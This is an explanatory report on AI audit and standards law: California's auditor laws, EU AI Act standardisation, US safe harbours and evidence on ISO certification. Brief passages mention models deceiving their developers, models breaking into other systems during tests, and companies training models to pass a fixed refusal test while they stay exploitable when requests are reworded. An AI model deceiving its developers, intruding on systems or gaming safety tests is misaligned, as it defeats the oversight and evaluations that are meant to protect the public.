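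California signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. One of them, SB 813, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These are auditors that have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version called them "super-auditors", able to judge whether a developer goes beyond minimum compliance. Auditors need this expertise to notice when a test measures the wrong thing.

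AB 1405 sets rules for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must, from 2029, join a public register. Auditors may not review their own work or assign staff who had a responsible role in the audited activity at the company within the past year. Their reports must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in access.

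An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company within twelve months of auditing it. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and accept a job with the company days later.

| Audit | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant's emissions | The regulator can act, but auditors wrote few bad reports |
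| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The same, with repeat measurements at some plants | The regulator can act |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave free credits | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model | Publication, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | All reasonably necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Publication with redactions, and a possible penalty |
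| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer, whatever the result | Not specified | Possible use as evidence in a lawsuit |
| California, AB 1405 | The company, from a public register | Usually the company | Not specified, but the report must list gaps | The company receives the report and needn't publish it |

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law "sends a clear message that California is taking the lead". The release calls the law a voluntary framework. Such a law could be seen as symbolic, since it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

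But the state may be preparing to require audits later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two California laws are a first step towards audit requirements. Once the register opens, the state will have the means to run such a requirement, but unless the legislature adds one, no frontier developer will have to hire a listed auditor.

SB 813 could have an effect in court sooner. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The research on employment cases suggests that a judge might count the audit in the defendant's favour without asking what the auditor tested and what it was unable to see. AB 1405's list of limitations should help, because the injured person's lawyers can point to what the auditor missed.

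### How far the Gujarat result carries over

Illinois and California both forbid paying an auditor according to the result. Gujarat's experience suggests this rule misses much of the problem. Auditors there had a reason to report false readings even without a contract that rewarded them, because they knew the plant would choose next year's auditor.

Suppose an AI auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor $2 million on average, even if the audit fee is fixed. The pressure may be greater than in Gujarat, because so few companies train frontier models that losing one client could cost an auditor a large share of its income.

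The Gujarat result therefore supports barring developers from choosing their auditors or paying them directly. Cost is not much of an obstacle, because if a state charged each large developer $3 million for its yearly audit and paid the auditors from the pool, a company above the $500 million threshold would pay at most 0.6 per cent of its revenue. The EU's power to appoint its own experts to evaluate a model is closer to Gujarat's arrangement than either state's law is.

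Random assignment is harder when few auditors are qualified. If only three firms can do the work and two have recently advised the developer, only one is eligible. Developers also have a legitimate worry about showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they didn't choose. A public agency could still select the auditor and let the developer object to a particular conflict of interest. This would lose the unpredictability of a lottery, but the auditor still wouldn't owe the job to the developer, which matters more.

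A more serious difference is that AI safety has no settled measures. Particulate matter has a legal limit, and a second team can return to the same chimney and measure it again. There is no such limit or repeatable measurement for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. Two honest auditors might choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions, so the state couldn't tell a dishonest report from a reasonable disagreement, and couldn't sensibly pay auditors for accuracy. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 on related grounds, arguing that a register was premature while AI auditing had no objective standards.

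This objection is much stronger for an auditor's judgements than for checks of fact. A second auditor can check the logs to see whether a developer ran the four tests it promised on the model it released. The investigators at OpenAI did a similar check when they traced messages back to transcripts. Repeat measurements like Gujarat's should therefore work quite well in an Illinois audit of whether a company kept its promises. They would help much less with the judgements that verification organisations would have to make under SB 813.

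Supporters of AB 1405 compare AI audits with audits of company accounts. American companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the audit firms' work. California's law is weaker and lets a state agency investigate a registered auditor when somebody reports misconduct. New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints, and it produced two in two years. A company that receives a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report.

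The regulator's role may be the hardest part of the experiment to copy. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* explains that Gujarat's pollution board was formally involved from the start, approved the changes and had members on the study team. Plants had reason to think the board would read the new reports and act on them, and factory owners could not ignore its powers, which included closing a plant. In Illinois, even if an honest auditor told the state exactly what a large developer had done wrong, the developer might still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to change its conduct.

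## How a voluntary technical standard becomes binding

Technical standards could give auditors the agreed measures of AI safety that they lack. Following a technical standard is voluntary, and companies often have to buy a copy. But a law can reward companies for following a standard, and in the European Union the reward is large enough that many companies will probably treat AI standards as compulsory.

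### From one word in the AI Act to a draft standard

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the risks those systems create. A provider of software that scores job applications, for instance, must identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk "acceptable", a level the Act doesn't define.

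Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission explained this approach in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and in 2025 it revised the request to match the final Act. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards organisations from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU.

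CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the EU AI Act to the committee's experts and warn them of problems, but they don't vote or write any of the text.

In May 2026 CEN and CENELEC put the committee's draft on risk management, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and anyone can comment. Under the draft, a provider first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists the ways its system could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, tests the system and compares the remaining risk with its criteria. After the system goes on sale, the provider has to keep collecting information and act on it.

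The draft standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The EU's legislators left it to the standards committee to define "acceptable", and the committee has left that decision to each provider. One provider of hiring software might allow its system to wrongly reject 2 per cent of qualified applicants, while a competitor might allow only 0.5 per cent. Both could follow the standard if they had objective evidence for their limits and took account of the state of the art.

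This approach has a precedent in ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, which also lets manufacturers set their own limits on acceptable risk. The Commission has accepted a European version of it. A committee of engineers may also be the wrong body to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate. But an outside assessor examines the riskier medical devices before they go on sale, whereas most providers of hiring or credit software will assess their own products.

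### Votes, citation and presumption of conformity

After the enquiry, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard, which does not yet have any special legal effect.

The European Commission then reviews the standard against the Act, as its *General FAQ* describes. Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The risk management draft may have difficulty meeting these criteria, since it lets each provider set its own limits. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The standard is then harmonised and has full legal effect.

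Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a provider that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so a provider that follows a quality management standard gets no protection for poor data or weak cybersecurity.

The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

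### What a company can do instead

A provider can ignore the standard, but it then has to describe its own solution in detail in its technical documentation and persuade the authorities that it meets the Act. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, a Romanian news report on EU standards, explains that this is hardest for small companies, which can't easily afford to develop their own test methods.

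Large companies also have reasons to follow the standard. Suppose a provider's own method would save it €200,000 but would make an authority 10 percentage points more likely to reject the product. If a rejection would cost €5 million in fines and lost sales, the added risk is an expected loss of €500,000, more than the saving. The provider would be better off following the standard, even if its engineers consider their own method safer.

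Some providers would also have to pay for an outside assessment. For certain biometric systems, the Act lets a provider assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Some product laws have a similar rule, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that manufacturers who can avoid an outside assessment under those laws don't lose that option just because they add high-risk AI.

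If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own substitutes, called common specifications. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for the AI Act, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Where the standards stand

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July with the words "This standard changes everything". *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the citation as a clear legal pathway for complying with Article 17.

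| Step | Quality management (Article 17) | Risk management (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | 2023, revised in 2025 | 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Enquiry | Autumn 2025 | From May 2026 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet |
| Duty applies to uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The quality management standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about May 2027, roughly half a year before providers need it. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the draft on logging, transparency and human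 oversight. If the Commission again takes three months to cite the standard, providers will have three more months to adapt.

Most of what JTC 21 has produced doesn't help a company comply with the Act. According to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité website, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and is developing 35 more. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

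The standards were delayed partly because the first request gave CEN and CENELEC about two years to write them. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. CEN and CENELEC also had to begin before legislators had finished the Act. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

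CEN and CENELEC couldn't save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because it defines risk in a fundamentally different way from the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks of harm to other people. A company could manage its own legal and commercial risks well and still sell software that treats applicants unfairly.

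In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency measure that lets them skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry result is positive, and leave any comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but a flawed standard could give companies legal protection before anyone has answered the criticisms of it. They don't seem to have used the measure for EN 18286, since iTeh Standards records a formal vote on it that closed in June 2026.

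### Who writes the standards

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in standards bodies. They objected that these bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, that consumer groups and other outsiders lacked the means to take part on equal terms, and that the European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

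Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in its January 2025 report *Bias baked in* and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

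The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they can hardly both describe the same group of people in the same way. The membership may have changed, some members may not have answered the questionnaire, or some consultants may have described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission can't easily check either, because the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The code of conduct for meetings also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

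The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the complainant's proposal to copy the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would bar everyone who works for an AI provider from serving on JTC 21.

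This is a good argument for letting industry take part, but a poor one for keeping employers secret. A rule that every expert must name their employer and clients would exclude nobody. It would also help readers interpret the draft, since they would judge a permissive clause differently if they knew that half the people who wrote it work for companies that will have to follow it.

Small companies and consumers are represented on the committee alongside industry. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But their means are modest. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on all standards, from toys to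 AI, while the European Trade Union Confederation receives €366,000. A large technology company could spend more than that on AI standards alone.

### Two court rulings

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a harmonised standard is after a dispute over a building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. When the builder sued, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, even though a private body had written it.

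In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard. It held that such a standard forms part of EU law once the European Commission has cited it, because citation gives it legal effects. It also relied on the Commission's control over how the standard is developed, including its duty to monitor the work and check the final draft. But it ruled that the presumption of conformity didn't settle whether stone supplied to a builder was good enough under the contract, which was a matter for Irish law.

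If standards are law, people should presumably be able to read them for free. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies hold the copyright and earn money from selling the standards. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to know the law that applies to them.

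The ruling should therefore let anyone obtain EN 18286 from the Commission on request. In October 2026 the Commission proposed making about 3,650 such standards free in online repositories. The proposal would also cut the average drafting time to four years, require wider participation and clarify the use of common specifications. Parliament and the member states have not yet considered it.

Neither ruling gives the public access while the committee is still writing the standard. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect and so isn't part of EU law, and that releasing minutes or working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court hadn't decided whether the public may see agendas,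 minutes and lists of participants.

In late November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations don't bind the Commission, but her concern seems right, because people who can read a standard only once it is finished can't influence it. The public enquiry gives outsiders one chance to comment on a draft, but it doesn't tell them whose proposals the committee accepted or rejected earlier.

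### The Code of Practice as a substitute

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, so it won't produce standards for the general-purpose models that power chatbots and agents. The Act provides for a Code of Practice for those models instead. Independent experts drafted the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. A standard usually takes six years.

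The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". It requires these providers to have a safety framework, evaluate their models, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and said it will focus on whether they follow the Code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

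By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The initial list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta has to show by other adequate means that it complies, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For a company with a large legal department, such requests are a nuisance but hardly a serious burden.

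OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the whole Code, but the Commission still sent them two rounds of questions in 2026. Signing may therefore make little difference unless the Commission treats a signatory's commitments as a real advantage when it decides on a fine. The Code probably matters more as a description of what the Commission expects, because a company that refuses to sign still has to convince officials who are likely to compare its methods with the Code's.

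### Safe harbours in American law

In the United States, legislatures, purchasing agencies and courts decide separately what legal weight a standard has. The country has no general equivalent of citation in the EU's Official Journal.

A legislature can create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination created a limited one. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The act named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The 2026 act that replaced it has no such defence, because it dropped the duties to prevent discrimination and manage risk that a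 framework could help a company meet.

ISO/IEC 42001 could help to protect a company in Colorado, but the European Commission found it unsuitable for much the same kind of system. The value of a safe harbour therefore depends partly on the standard it names. Colorado's legislature didn't rely on the standard alone, because the defence also required the company to have fixed the violation.

NIST's framework lists many suggested outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and each organisation chooses the ones that suit it. It has no minimum score, so a judge would find it hard to decide whether a company had complied. That uncertainty could let a careless company claim protection after doing very little and leave careful companies unsure whether they had done enough.

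Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself if it discovered a violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complied with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. Companies may seldom need this defence, because the law mostly forbids intentional misconduct, such as building an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully.

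### Disclosure, contracts and negligence

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe best practices, including national and international standards, in its safety framework, but does not reward developers for following those standards. The duty is to describe, so a developer that makes little use of standards might comply by explaining its approach. But SB 53 also holds a developer to its own framework, so a developer that writes "we evaluate every model according to this standard" makes that voluntary standard binding on itself.

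Governments can also make a standard binding by writing it into their purchasing contracts. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet a NIST cybersecurity standard, and a contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued for defrauding the government. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it hadn't met cybersecurity requirements in its defence and space contracts.

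The same method would work for AI without a new safety statute. Its reach depends on how much a developer wants government business. A company that earns 1 per cent of its revenue from government might give up the contract if compliance is expensive, but one that earns 30 per cent probably couldn't.

Standards also matter when somebody sues a developer for negligence. The injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a court may look at published standards to decide what reasonable care involves. A developer that ignored a widely used safety standard will have trouble explaining why, even though no law required it.

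Following the standard helps a developer defend a negligence suit but doesn't guarantee that it will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugboats had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that radios were cheap and useful, and that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI standard written largely by people from the industry, and find a developer negligent for omitting an inexpensive test that the standard didn't require.

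## Why the distinction breaks down for technical standards

A court that consults an AI standard in a negligence case gives legal weight to a document that no legislature passed. It is hard to say whether such a document is symbolic or instrumental, and one can argue that the question makes no sense for technical standards. The argument has four premises:

1. A standard has no single enactor whose purpose could be symbolic or instrumental, because a committee agrees on the text by consensus.
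2. A standard can change conduct without sanctions, by coordinating buyers, suppliers and engineers.
3. A standard's signal can be its means of control, because a certificate influences buyers, insurers and courts when a company displays it.
4. A standard often defines the measure by which people judge safety, so no independent yardstick shows whether it controls anything.

The premises are not equally strong, and each faces a good objection.

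### Whose purpose a standard serves

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned. The definition doesn't require unanimity, so a clause can stay in a standard because one expert wanted it and nobody else cared enough to oppose it.

People can also disagree about the purpose of a finished standard. ISO 14001, published in 1996, tells organisations how to set up an environmental management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks they use to manage their effects on the environment. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) says the standard's explicit goal is to improve businesses' environmental performance and regulatory compliance. But the Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) says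 that its makers did not intend it as a policy instrument, and that it could even be counterproductive without transparency and accountability.

The objection to the first premise is that committee members have identifiable interests. Bell (1997), for example, wrote *The ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Standard* as both a lead negotiator for the US delegation and a lawyer helping clients on three continents implement the standard. This isn't improper, since committees need people who know the subject, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask who benefits from each clause. A manufacturer gains from flexible wording, a consultant from complicated procedures and a certification company from yearly audits. Anyone who knew which of them had proposed a clause could make a reasonable guess at its purpose. Outsiders usually can't do this for the European committee on AI standards, because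 they don't see the early drafts or the names of the experts' employers.

The lack of a single enactor does little to set standards apart from laws, because a legislature has no single motive either. It is a reason to avoid claims about a standard's motive, but anyone can still examine what the standard requires and what companies do in response.

### Changing conduct without a penalty

Suppose a company sells AI software to ten banks, and each bank sends its own safety questionnaire that costs $20,000 to answer. If the banks agree to accept one standard assessment that costs $60,000, the company saves $140,000. It will adopt the standard even though nobody would fine it for refusing. Its engineers may then build their tools around the assessment, and its suppliers may have to provide the same information.

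Buyers can also require suppliers to meet a voluntary standard. Potoski and Prakash report that Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. A supplier that refused would not have broken any law, but it could have lost a very large customer.

Standards can therefore change conduct without legal sanctions, as the second premise claims. But companies can also coordinate on a practice that does nothing for safety. The software company saves $140,000 whether the common assessment detects dangerous products or merely collects signatures. A bank acting alone has little reason to ask for a better assessment, because it would have to negotiate one separately and probably pay for it.

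Failures to meet some standards show up quickly. If a shipping container doesn't match the standard dimensions, the crane operator finds out the same day. A useless safety assessment can stay in use for years, because on most days nothing would go wrong even if no one did the assessment.

*TVS Sidekick* (2025) is a company's own account of how a standard changed its work. TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain business, used ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, while deploying an assistant built on a large language model. It compared the standard's requirements with its existing management systems, chose metrics for the assistant and monitored them. These are real activities, but the account can't show how much of this a conscientious company would have done without the standard, or whether the assistant became safer.

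### The certificate as a signal

Edelman could separate the reassurance a statute gives the public from the benefits it delivers. The two are harder to separate for a certificate, because the company is rewarded for its effort through the reassurance the certificate gives. Potoski and Prakash compare ISO 14001 to a club whose members do extra work in return for a good reputation. At one plant, managers flew an ISO 14001 flag. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine American environmental regulators, all of whom took the certificate as a sign of some commitment. One called it the "gold standard" among such programmes, but added that very few regulators would give a certified facility an automatic pass.

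If buyers and regulators treat certified companies better, the benefits of displaying a certificate can justify the work needed to earn it. The certificate can then be both a symbol and part of how companies are controlled. But buyers can learn something from it only if careless companies find it harder to obtain than careful ones do, which is the condition for a costly signal.

A high price doesn't guarantee that certification separates careful companies from careless ones. Setting up an ISO 14001 environmental management system and having it independently audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility in the early 2000s. If a careful company and a careless one both pay $100,000, the payment shows only that both could afford it.

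The cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification may depend on a company's existing management systems rather than on how careful it is with AI. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) suggests that an organisation with an information security management system can add an AI management system with minimal effort, because the two standards share a structure. If certification cost such a company $50,000 and a start-up without any management system $200,000, a careless company with good paperwork would pay a quarter of what a careful start-up pays. Competitors would then learn more from the certificate about the company's administration than about its models.

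The companies that sought ISO 14001 certificates weren't simply the best ones. In Potoski and Prakash's data, the facilities least likely to certify were those that had always obeyed clean air rules and those that had always broken them. Their predicted probability of certifying was about 1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for facilities that had broken the rules about half the time. Perhaps facilities with mixed records had the most to gain from a better reputation.

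### Whether certified companies behave differently

A certificate that doesn't identify the best companies could still improve those that obtain it. To test this, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with clean air rules. They used each facility's size, emissions, inspections and earlier record to estimate how likely it was to seek a certificate, and adjusted the comparison for that likelihood. They concluded that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

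The unadjusted difference was much smaller. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on the adjustments, which imply that the certified facilities would have done considerably worse than average without certification. This may be true, but nobody can observe it directly. Some facilities may also have obtained their certificates late in the two-year measurement period.

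Studies of pollution itself disagree:

- Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others in a sample of over 3,000, despite the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions.
- Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi (2021), in *The impact of ISO 14001 on firm environmental and economic performance*, found that adopting the standard lowered carbon emissions per unit of output among 583 listed companies in 46 countries. The effect was larger in countries where the public cared less about the environment.
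- Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found a significant reduction in toxic releases among the top 10 per cent of polluters in American transport equipment manufacturing.
- *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that didn't, over twelve years. It reported no statistically significant difference in at least some of the six environmental areas it covered.

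Aravind and Christmann (2011) offered an explanation for such mixed results by comparing certified facilities according to how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in environmental performance. Facilities that implemented the standard well outperformed uncertified ones, but those that implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the poor implementers had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

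A buyer can't see this difference, because both groups hold the same certificate. If half of certified facilities cut pollution by 10 per cent and the other half don't cut it at all, the average cut is 5 per cent, which describes neither group. The difference is a clear case of decoupling, although the study can't show that thorough implementation caused the better results, since well-managed facilities may implement standards thoroughly and also pollute less for other reasons.

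Research on two other standards suggests that a management system helps mainly with the problem it addresses. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters of ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. But their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries didn't fall.

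OHSAS 18001, by contrast, covered health and safety at work. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and certification then reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20 per cent. The certificate was therefore an accurate signal to buyers, and it also seems to have changed what companies did. As with Responsible Care, however, employers had their own reasons to prevent accidents.

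### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 resembles these older standards in form. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certification is voluntary, and a certificate from an accredited body typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. An organisation has to assess its AI risks and the likely impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society. But the standard doesn't define which risks are too high, so the organisation has to base that decision on a law, a contract or its own circumstances.

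A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out this limit, as does the standard for certification bodies. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) therefore proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis of the system to the auditor's findings.

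Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its models later broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both can be true because an auditor can approve a company's procedures without examining how its models behave. The certified procedures may still have prevented other problems or helped Anthropic find these.

No study seems to have compared incidents at certified and uncertified AI companies yet. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 only in December 2023, so the earliest three-year certificates are just approaching renewal. The results for ISO 14001 suggest a future study should measure how thoroughly companies implement the standard as well as whether they hold a certificate.

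### Two invented clauses

A standard usually contains many clauses, and they can fail in different ways. Consider two invented ones:

- **Process clause:** "The organisation shall document and follow a process for assessing how people could misuse its AI system."
- **Outcome clause:** "The system shall comply with no more than 2 per cent of the harmful requests in Test T."

Suppose Test T contains 1,000 requests, such as one for help breaking into a bank's network. A model passes if it helps with 20 or fewer.

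A company could satisfy the process clause by meeting every three months to list possible misuses and mark each one "acceptable". An auditor would find the minutes and a signature, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

The clause would still change something. The company has to make somebody responsible for the subject, and that person may notice a danger nobody had considered. The minutes also show what the company knew. If it recorded that criminals might use its model against banks and then did nothing, an injured bank's lawyers would want to read that page. (This could also encourage the company to keep its minutes vague.)

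The idea has a precedent in law. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a programme that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990, which targeted the internal management of large chemical facilities to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents. Process rules are useful when companies differ too much for one numerical limit, or when regulators don't yet know what the limit should be.

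A company could satisfy the outcome clause by training its model to refuse the 1,000 requests in Test T. The model might then help with only 20 of them, but with 300 when somebody rewords them. Even a score of 2 per cent achieved without training on the test requests may give little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

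This clause would also have real effects. A company whose model scores 10 per cent would have to improve it or give up the certificate. An improved model would give less help to people who try a harmful request once and give up. A second tester could also repeat the measurement, as the inspectors in Gujarat did with dust, whereas a meeting about misuse can't be repeated in the same way.

Tartaro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, argues that technical standards can't supply the technical means for carrying out vague and contestable requirements. The outcome clause gives a specific number, but someone still has to choose the 2 per cent by judging how much harm is tolerable. Measuring whether a model scores 2 per cent doesn't establish whether 2 per cent is safe enough.

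### When the standard supplies the measure

If buyers and regulators come to treat Test T as the definition of safety, every model that passes is safe by definition. A fall in average scores from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would be equally consistent with the standard working and with companies training for the test, but supporters would cite it as proof that the standard works.

The fourth premise is therefore about validity, meaning how well a test measures what people use it to measure. Repeating Test T can show that its results are consistent, but not that they are valid. To show validity, someone has to compare the results with evidence from outside the test, such as how often real users get harmful help.

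Evidence from ordinary use can expose a bad measure. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed the official American emissions test because their software detected the test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases during ordinary driving. The official test controlled which cars could be sold without controlling their emissions on the road.

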